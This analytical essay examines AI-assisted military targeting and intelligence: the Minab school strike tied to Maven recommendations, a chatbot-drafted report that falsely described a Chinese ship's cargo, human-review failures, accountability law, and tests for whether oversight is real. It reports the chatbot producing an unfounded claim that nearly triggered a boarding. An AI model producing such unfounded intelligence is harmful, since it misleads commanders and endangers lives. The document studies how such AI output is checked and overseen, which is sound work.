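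One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The cancelled boarding supports the claim that the report was badly wrong. The remark about a war is the source's opinion, although boarding a Chinese ship could have led to a clash. CNN never learned what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot judge how the chatbot went wrong. It may have invented a detail, misread a real one, or combined an accurate manifest with an intercepted message about something else.

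The government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer CNN, and Central Command did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP, whose account appears in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). In Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026), a defence official declined to discuss particular reports or alleged plans, but said the department remained committed to "rigorous verification" of all intelligence.

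Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for inspectors general to investigate both cases and find out whether the government had kept other serious failures quiet. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. Their letter relies on press reports, so it gives the two stories political weight without adding evidence.

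The senators also wrote that professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No reviewer in the experiments came close to that standard. A more realistic one would require each report to identify the claims that AI produced and link them to their sources, so that a reader who is about to send aircraft can check the most important claims. Even a rule like the NGA's notice for wholly machine-generated products might not have covered the ship report, because a human analyst helped make it.

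### Who reviewed what, and what they could see

Several people had a chance to stop the Minab strike. Staff at the Defense Intelligence Agency could have updated the label, planners could have questioned Maven's recommendation, and a commander could have refused it. The analyst who wrote the note had apparently looked at the site and understood what it was. If the accounts are right, the analyst had no authority over the target, and the people who did had an outdated record. There was also evidence outside the classified systems. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites a Reuters finding that a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

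In the ship case, the analyst was the first reviewer of the chatbot's answer and could presumably see the intelligence about the manifest. This may be a textbook case of automation bias, as Keating thinks it looks, but that would require the analyst to have had evidence against the answer or an obvious way to get it, and CNN's report does not establish either. Readers of the finished report were in a weaker position because they saw a conclusion in the usual format, possibly with no sign that a chatbot had reached it. The officials who stopped the operation seem to have been the only people who went back to the material behind the conclusion.

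The table considers five changes that might have produced a different result. Its answers assume that the anonymous sources are broadly right.

| Change | The school | The ship |
|---|---|---|
| Another approval | Little help if the extra officer saw the same old label | Little help if the extra officer saw only the finished report |
| A longer pause | Helpful if somebody used it to look at recent evidence | Probably helpful, since a late second look did stop the boarding |
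| Fresher data | Probably decisive, if it reached the planners | Unknown, because no source has said that the data were old |
| Visible sources | Some help, but officials reportedly ignored warnings about the label's age | Probably helpful, because readers could have compared the claim with the manifest |
| More staff | Plausibly decisive, if civilian-harm specialists had assessed the site | Unknown, because no source has described the staffing |

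Requiring another signature is the weakest remedy in both cases. It would have made the procedure look stricter, but an additional officer with the same information would have reached the same answer.

A pause would have done little harm at Minab, because the target was a building and the United States chose when to start the war. Spending half an hour on each of the 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, or one week for 13 people, which is a small team for a military that could strike 1,000 targets in a day. Surprise may have required hitting many sites at once when the war started, but planners could have checked the targets earlier, unless they drew up the list at the last moment. The public accounts do not establish when they drew it up.

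Occasional excessive caution would also have done little harm. Suppose that the school was the only wrong target among the 1,000, and that reviewers had an even chance of catching it but also wrongly held back 5% of the valid targets. About 50 valid targets would have waited for another look. Judged by accuracy alone, these reviewers would have made the list much worse, but most of the delayed targets, if they were buildings, would still have been there the next day.

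There was also time for a check in the ship case. Cargo ships are slow and an interception takes hours to arrange, so officials could have asked for the underlying intelligence before aircraft took off, but they asked only just in time. CNN's account does not explain what prompted them, which may be the most useful missing fact. If a standing rule requires someone to check the sources before any boarding, the system worked, though later than it should have. But if one official happened to have doubts, the same report might have led to a boarding on another day.

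### Three explanations

The term "AI failure" fits the ship report better than the Minab strike, because a chatbot misidentified the ship's cargo and the false claim apparently did not exist before that. At Minab, the false label was older than the software that used it. A better model might not have helped if it had treated the Defense Intelligence Agency's record as authoritative, as a conscientious junior officer might also have done. Still, Maven may have made the label more dangerous, because a recommendation can look like a new judgement about a site when it only repeats an old one.

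People inclined to defend the technology see an old kind of intelligence failure. In May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that July that the agency had been aiming at an arms-procurement headquarters. The databases that should have protected the embassy did not contain its new address, and one officer's doubts about the target did not stop the strike. The bombing closely resembles the Minab strike, and it involved no modern AI. Jacquelyn Schneider makes a similar point about the Chinese ship report when she remarks that there were always bad intelligence officers.

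Semafor's sources likewise blamed people for the school strike. Semafor argued that AI might have prevented it, since software can take in far more information than the existing human-led process, and an internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible, but only if somebody has set the system to look for civilian use. The same capacity also lets a military prepare more targets, which makes "an old failure made faster" a more serious charge than it sounds. If an army checks each target as badly as before but attacks ten times as many, it will make roughly ten times as many mistakes of this kind.

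The organisation itself can also be at fault. Before the war, the Pentagon had been building a programme to reduce civilian harm, with a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. ProPublica interviewed Bryant, a former senior adviser whom cuts had forced out of government, and reported that the mission had been dissolved as Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. A letter from Crow, Warren and other members of Congress cites the inspector general's May 2026 report on the loss of staff from this work across the department. Bloomberg's account connects the cuts to the strike because these specialists did not assess the school. Nobody can say for certain whether they would have assessed it, among 1,000 targets, with a full staff.

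Organisation also matters in the ship case. In January Hegseth published a strategy to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers to military AI. According to The Jerusalem Post, it aimed to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models at every level of classification. CNN found that parts of the military and the intelligence agencies used different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. An analyst could therefore have a powerful tool without clear instructions for checking its answers.

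Of the three explanations, organisation explains the most about the Minab strike. It covers the old label, the missed note, the ignored warnings and the absent specialists, whereas a software fault would explain only the recommendation. In the ship case, the chatbot made the original error and weak checking let it spread. Both judgements could change if the Pentagon publishes its findings. For instance, a log of what Maven displayed might show that it hid the warnings or gave the school a high score for reasons internal to the software.

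### Adding AI checks after Minab

The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg's story of 22 September, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir responded to the strike with dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Planners also receive more open-source information about civilian activity near targets. The military has tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before commanders authorise strikes.

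These changes address the known fault much better than another signature would. A flag that reads "playground visible since 2016" would give the analyst something specific to check, but a green tick marked "intelligence verified" would not. Based on the published descriptions, the new functions could produce either.

Whether the AI check fixes human review depends on what reviewers do with the targets it does not flag. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets are wrong and reviewers alone catch four, leaving six. The military then adds an AI check that flags seven of the ten, and the reviewers investigate and remove all seven. If they examine the other targets as carefully as before, they will catch about one of the remaining three, so about two wrong targets will stay on the list. If they stop looking at unflagged targets, all three will stay.

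In this example the AI check is worth having even when it replaces human review, because it catches more errors than the reviewers did. But suppose it draws on the same old records as the original recommendation and flags only two of the ten wrong targets. If reviewers now look only at flagged targets, they will leave eight wrong ones on the list, compared with six before the upgrade. Reviewers may well rely on the flags in this way, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator often missed events that their computer did not announce.

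The military could measure the danger in an exercise. It could add known schools and clinics, deliberately mislabelled as military sites, to a practice list and count how many the software flags. It could then count how many of the unflagged ones the reviewers find with the AI check on and with it off. If the reviewers find fewer with it on, the check has begun to replace their work. The test must not run on any system from which a commander could order a strike.

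Adding flags will not help if people can ignore them. According to CNN's sources, the platform already contained warnings about old intelligence before the war. A stronger design would keep a flagged target off the strike list until a named analyst had resolved the warning and recorded the evidence. If the software flagged 15% of 1,000 targets and each took half an hour to resolve, the work would occupy ten analysts for a day. A commander in a hurry would have to supply those analysts or accept a shorter list. Keeping false alarms down would also matter, because officers who find nearly every warning pointless will look for a way around the rule.

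Maven still cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases. An analyst who uses it to discover a school must get another office to change the record, and until then a planner using the database may still find the old label. The restriction has a sensible purpose, because later users might take a mistaken inference as fact if software could rewrite official records. The better solution is for a person to approve each correction and for every system that holds a copy of the record to receive the new label within hours. If this arrangement had existed before February, the analyst's note might have led to the school's removal from the list.

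The reported changes concern target planning, so they would not necessarily have affected the ship report, which an analyst wrote with a chatbot. The report would have passed an AI check of its format and style, because AI had already put it into the standard form. Asking a second chatbot whether the cargo claim was plausible might have helped, but the chatbot might also have repeated the error if it had drawn on the same intercepts. A more useful check would have shown the sentence about nuclear components next to the manifest entry that supposedly supported it, so that the reader could compare them.

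## Who is responsible, and how an agency can show that its review is real

Better data and clearer warnings may prevent some mistakes, but others will still happen, and somebody has to answer for them. Agencies therefore have a reason to require human approval even where it barely improves accuracy. Software cannot stand trial, be demoted or explain itself to a bereaved family. If an officer approves each strike, a court or a superior can ask that officer for reasons.

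Many people want a human decision-maker. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. Support for military AI fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

But an officer who accepted a score of 85 without opening the file can report only that the score was 85. Accountability therefore requires the same meaningful review that accuracy does.

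### Blaming the nearest operator

Crootof and colleagues apply the term "moral crumple zone", coined by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, to the captain of the USS John McCain. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that when the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what it did.

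One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. They then cut back the emergency cooling, which made the accident worse. Early accounts focused on the operators' errors, while a presidential commission also faulted their training and procedures and the control room.

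Approval logs can direct blame in the same way. An investigator who starts with the log of a mistaken strike will find the name of the officer who pressed "approve", but probably not the name of whoever set the threshold, cut the number of reviewers or accepted the software from the contractor.

An operator can still be at fault. The analyst behind the false report on the Chinese ship may deserve some blame for not checking the chatbot's claim, though blaming only the analyst would be unfair if the command had set no clear rules for checking. Investigators should ask whether the organisation had given the operator the means to carry out a meaningful review.

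### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" is an attempt to describe what makes someone properly answerable for what a system does. According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and within a year it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). As Liu and Xu explain, they built on a theory of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons, and if that way of deciding is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this to people and machines working together, and set two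 conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** the outcome can be traced to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

Suppose a school bus parks beside the depot an hour before a planned strike. The system as a whole tracks this reason not to strike if the bus changes the outcome, either because the software withdraws its recommendation or because an officer sees the bus and refuses. If the software has no category for buses and the officer sees only a score, tracking fails, even though a person approved the strike. Tracing fails too if the officer does not know what the score means, the engineers never learned how the army would use it, and the commander assumed the lawyers had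 checked.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. The Canadian malware tool could meet both without that approval if it responds to the relevant facts and someone who understands its errors is accountable for them.

Some relevant reasons are hard to put into software. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that under British targeting doctrine, the legal adviser judges whether the force could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser judges whether it should. A lawful strike on an enemy commander might still split a coalition or lose the help of local people. Summers thinks that Western armies cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements humans will continue to make.

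A critic could object that almost any system tracks somebody's reasons. If a commander has a reason for wanting 5,000 targets, software that supplies them is tracking that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven exclude such cases by requiring *relevant moral* reasons, but people disagree about which reasons qualify. Liu and Xu acknowledge that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition, and mention American criticism that it is subjective and ambiguous. The conditions still help an investigator, who can look for a fact that should have changed the outcome and for a person who understood enough to answer for it.

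### The reply from command responsibility

Many officers would say that armies solved this problem long ago. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that targeting is still a command process, in which analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and a commander decides. The US Army's targeting manual makes commanders the final authority on targets and the acceptable level of risk. On this view, the choice of software, its threshold and the number of reviewers are command decisions, and commanders answer for them as they would for posting too few sentries.

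This is a good reply to the claim that AI leaves nobody responsible. If the officers' accounts of Lavender are right, the army knew about the 10% error rate and still allowed very short checks. Whoever made that decision had far more control over the number of mistaken killings than an officer who had 20 seconds to check each name.

In criminal law, though, command responsibility is narrower than in everyday use. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under their control if the commander knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Software cannot commit a crime, and an officer who honestly believes a false recommendation may not have committed one either. The commander would then not be liable under this rule, even if understaffing made the mistake likely.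 Military discipline can cover more conduct, but it depends on superiors who may have made the staffing decision themselves. The state may also owe reparation, but that does not establish who should have acted differently.

The chain of command also leaves out the contractor's engineers. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, argues that developers' decisions determine more of the outcome as a system becomes more autonomous (*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). A commander can answer for choosing a tool, but not for a fault that its maker knew about and did not disclose.

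Command responsibility can therefore cover most of the important choices, provided the agency records who made them. For each system, it could keep a signed list of the people who accepted the test results and set the threshold and staffing level. After a mistaken strike, investigators could then identify those people as well as the reviewer.

### What the rules require

Official rules seldom require a person to approve each output. The best-known American rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The 2023 text requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement covers how a weapon is designed, so a weapon that picks its own targets can meet it. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version made clear what level is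 appropriate or who decides.

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* also has a large gap, because it does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Software that only recommends targets to people therefore seems to fall outside it, however much those people rely on the recommendations.

President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, in a memorandum of 5 June known as NSPM-11. The memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also replaced the Biden administration's rules on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the old rules as a burden that imposed "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC takes the opposite view in *White House Publishes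 National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), saying that the new text pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

NSPM-11 requires AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and correct it when necessary. This describes human-on-the-loop supervision. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use and privacy. The memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a more detailed policy and a classified annex. The intelligence agencies' 2020 ethics principles also commit them to tempering "technological guidance" with human judgment, especially where an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights. Under NSPM-11, the agencies must bring their existing guidance into line with the new policy.

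The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) states that the appropriate level of human oversight depends on the system's design, the mission and the context. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, points out that JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight", and that a related policy commits to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Knighton also uses the phrase "context appropriate" for human involvement. The 2022 strategy adds that AI in defence has no single overall owner, which makes responsibility harder to trace.

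Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most detailed of these rules. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For some kinds of remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. These duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

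The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 could therefore apply to face-matching software in a police station but not to the same software in an intelligence service. Security bodies are still subject to some other European rules. For example, the law on passenger data requires staff to review each match before the police receive it.

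In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for human control and judgement in tasks and decisions that may have serious consequences for people's lives. It accepts that software can help people make such decisions, so long as it does not replace them. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Alvarez, 2024), a post on the ICRC's blog, goes further and argues that people cannot properly understand how these systems reach their results. The post is a contributor's opinion, not the ICRC's official position.

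| Rule or position | Approval, supervision or design? | Does it cover decision support? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Design that allows "appropriate" judgment | Apparently not, unless it is part of a weapon system | Senior Pentagon officials, before most autonomous weapons go into development and again before fielding |
| US memorandum NSPM-11 | Supervision, with named accountability | Yes | Commanders and agency heads |
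| UK strategy and JSP 936 | Any of the three, depending on context | Yes | The Ministry of Defence |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design for supervision, with approval by two people for some biometric matches | Yes, but not for purely military or national security use | Providers first, then national authorities |
| ICRC position | Human judgement in grave decisions | Yes | Nobody, because it is not binding |

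Using the word "appropriate" is defensible in a rule that has to cover both firewalls and missiles. But in the American and British systems, the people who decide what is appropriate mostly work for the organisation that wants to use the software. A unit that allows 20 seconds per target could call that appropriate for a fast-moving war, and an outsider could not use the rule's wording to prove it wrong.

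Members of Congress have tried to tighten the American rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a measure by Senator Mark Kelly that would write the directive's policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not describe what that judgment would look like. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* read the proposals as extending governance to decision support, which would close the directive's gap. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described final passage as uncertain.

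A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would go further in one respect, by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI. An inspector could check whether they had. The bill would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, but the word "or" means that supervision without approval would be enough.

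### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Like governments and commanders, Anthropic has tried to set limits. It sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, describes the administration as pressing Anthropic to drop human-in-the-loop requirements.

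The government's case rests on democratic authority and reliability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a general, but neither voters nor soldiers choose a company's executives. A force that depends on a model also needs to know that the model's maker will not switch it off or alter it during an operation. NSPM-11 made this policy by directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) warned contractors that agencies must also end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" against the policy.

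On the company's side, developers may know their model's weaknesses better than a customer does, and if they share responsibility for what it does, they have a reason to refuse uses they think it is unfit for. Suppliers in many industries attach conditions to what they sell. The public rules also leave much open. The Pentagon's directive, for example, does not define "appropriate", so a developer who worries about autonomous weapons cannot rely on those rules to settle the matter.

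Courts have split over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

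This dispute conflates a supplier's power to agree terms before a sale with the technical power to interfere afterwards. A government has a strong reason to deny any supplier the power to interfere, since soldiers could die if a system failed during an operation. That reason does not apply to terms agreed in advance, because the government can read them and buy from someone else. However, such terms may achieve little on secret networks, where a company might not be able to see how its customer uses the model.

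The restriction on autonomous weapons would not have settled how decision support is used. If, as the Pentagon says, people approved the strikes that Maven helped plan in Iran, those strikes would not have counted as fully autonomous. The outcome of the dispute will not change how much time reviewers have or what evidence they are given.

### Oversight rules that protect bad systems

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies, most of them for civilian government. Green found that the policies rely on people to catch errors that research suggests people often cannot catch. The policies then make flawed software look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate tool by pointing to the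 person who checks it, and can blame that person when the check fails.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. If the agency could not show that people were able to oversee the algorithm, it could not use human oversight to justify adopting it.

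Critics of military AI have reached similar conclusions. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, heard five witnesses from organisations that included Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), listed decision support among its concerns. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The commission cannot pass laws, so the testimony matters mainly if members use it in bills such as those on the Pentagon's directive.

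In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch makes the more specific demand that states keep the speed and scale of these systems "within the cognitive capacities of users" and make sure that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice. An agency could measure whether it meets the first part. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that without ways to hold people to account, Senator Kelly's measure might preserve only "the appearance of human control", a point close to Green's.

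The Pentagon can reply that it already designs around its users. Stanley (2026), its AI chief, told Congress in May that Maven's engineers had worked alongside service members, studied how they did their jobs and built tools to "amplify human judgment". Human-centred design recommends this kind of observation. Stanley also reported that the number of users had increased fourfold and that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. But these figures measure adoption and speed, which could both rise while reviewers missed more mistakes.

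Green's proposal is less practical in wartime, because an army that is losing ground cannot wait a year for public approval, and evidence about one version of the software may be out of date after the next update. Human targeting without AI never had to pass such a test, and it led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A fairer rule would require an agency to compare the tool and its reviewers with the process they replace. If together they overlook fewer schools than the old process did, waiting until they are perfect would lead to more deaths. An agency can make that comparison on old cases before a war starts, and repeat a shorter version after each major update.

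### Tests an inspector could run

To make such a comparison, an inspector would need the system's logs, private conversations with reviewers and permission to insert test cases. Each of the following tests can mislead an inspector who uses it alone.

**Time per decision.** Average times hide quick approvals. The inspector could first measure how long an experienced reviewer needs to open the original photograph, check its date and read any attached notes. If that takes 50 seconds and 260 of a week's 400 approvals took less, at least 65% of the approvals went through without this minimum check. Long times are much weaker evidence that the reviewer made the check, because the reviewer may have been on the telephone. The number of steps is also a poor guide. Small Wars Journal cites a New Yorker report that Maven users needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it, but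 it matters more whether any of those clicks opened the evidence.

**Override rates.** An agency may point out that its reviewers reject 5% of recommendations, which proves that they sometimes say no. In the terms of the earlier formula,

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

so the same rate can come from very different reviewers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. One reviewer rejects 40 wrong ones and 10 correct ones, which leaves 20 errors in total. Another rejects 50 at random, of which only two or three are likely to be wrong, and ends up with about 95 errors, nearly twice as many as the software would have made alone. Both have an override rate of 5%. A falling rate is just as ambiguous, since the software may have improved or the reviewers may have given up. A rate of zero over thousands of difficult cases is a warning, although even that could mean that analysts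 removed the bad recommendations earlier.

**Planted errors.** Planting known wrong cases gives an estimate of *c*, and planting known correct ones gives an estimate of *w*. The override rate alone cannot separate the two. The inspector should choose the cases, because an agency testing itself may plant easy ones. Some of the wrong cases, such as a clinic with an old military label, should look convincing in the software and be wrong only according to evidence elsewhere. The test should take place without warning on a busy shift. A reviewer who catches all 30 of 30 planted errors could still be missing up to about one error in ten.

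The inspector can test tracking with two versions of a practice case that are identical except that one shows a playground beside the building. If the software and its reviewers treat both versions alike, the system does not respond to a reason that should affect the decision.

**Access to sources.** The inspector could pick 20 past approvals and ask the reviewers to find the original evidence for each, starting from the screen they normally use. The time this takes, and the number of sources they cannot open, would show what they could have checked. The House bill's requirement for a source that is not AI would help, but an outdated record could meet it. The old military record that labelled the Minab school as a base was not an AI source, and a planner who compared Maven's recommendation with it would have found that they agreed. The second source must therefore be independent of the first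 and recent enough to show what is there now.

**Staffing.** An inspector can use staff rotas to check whether reviewers have as much time for each alert as the agency's procedure promises. For example, six reviewers who each have six hours a day for reviewing have 2,160 minutes between them. If 240 alerts arrive in a day, they have nine minutes for each, so they cannot meet a procedure that promises twelve. If a crisis brings 480 alerts, the time falls to four and a half minutes. The inspector should do this calculation for the busiest days of the past year and find out what the agency did on those days.

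**Protection for those who refuse.** The rules should say that a refusal stops the action, and that anyone who overrules it must sign their name and give a reason. The inspector can then read every refusal from the past year and see what happened next to the target and the reviewer, including whether the reviewers who refused most often received worse appraisals or moved to other jobs. A handful of cases is not enough to prove retaliation, so confidential interviews matter too. The inspector should also check whether commanders set approval quotas, because each refusal makes a quota harder to meet.

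Protection must cover honest mistakes in approving strikes and in refusing or delaying them. Reviewers punished only for approving bad strikes have reason to refuse good ones, while those punished only for delay have reason to approve everything. Reviewers who looked at the evidence and recorded a sensible judgement should be protected even if it turned out wrong.

### Checking what outsiders cannot see

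Secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside the agency to run these tests. A journalist cannot plant a false target in a classified queue, and the family of someone killed in a strike will not see the log. Outsiders usually have to rely on leaks, as they have in the case of the Minab school. They cannot even read all the rules, because NSPM-11 has a classified annex.

Some of the secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew a team's workload limit could exploit it, and detailed test results would show which disguises work. But the same secrecy protects an agency whose reviewers do nothing useful, and outsiders cannot tell the two situations apart.

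People with security clearances can check an agency's review on the public's behalf. The Pentagon's inspector general can see classified records, and the office's report on staff losses in civilian-harm work shows that it can produce unwelcome findings. Its independence has limits, since President Trump dismissed the inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025. Congressional committees can demand briefings, if members know what to ask for. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) proposed an independent, bipartisan board to oversee AI in national security. Such a board could carry out the public review, the second half of Green's proposal, on behalf of people who are not allowed to see the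 evidence.

An agency could also publish more than it does without helping an enemy. It could release last year's catch rate on planted errors for the whole organisation, the share of approvals made in less than the minimum time, and the number of refusals that commanders overruled. None of these figures would identify a target or reveal this week's staffing. The agency would still control what it counted, so the inspector should choose the measures before the year begins and confirm the totals at the end.
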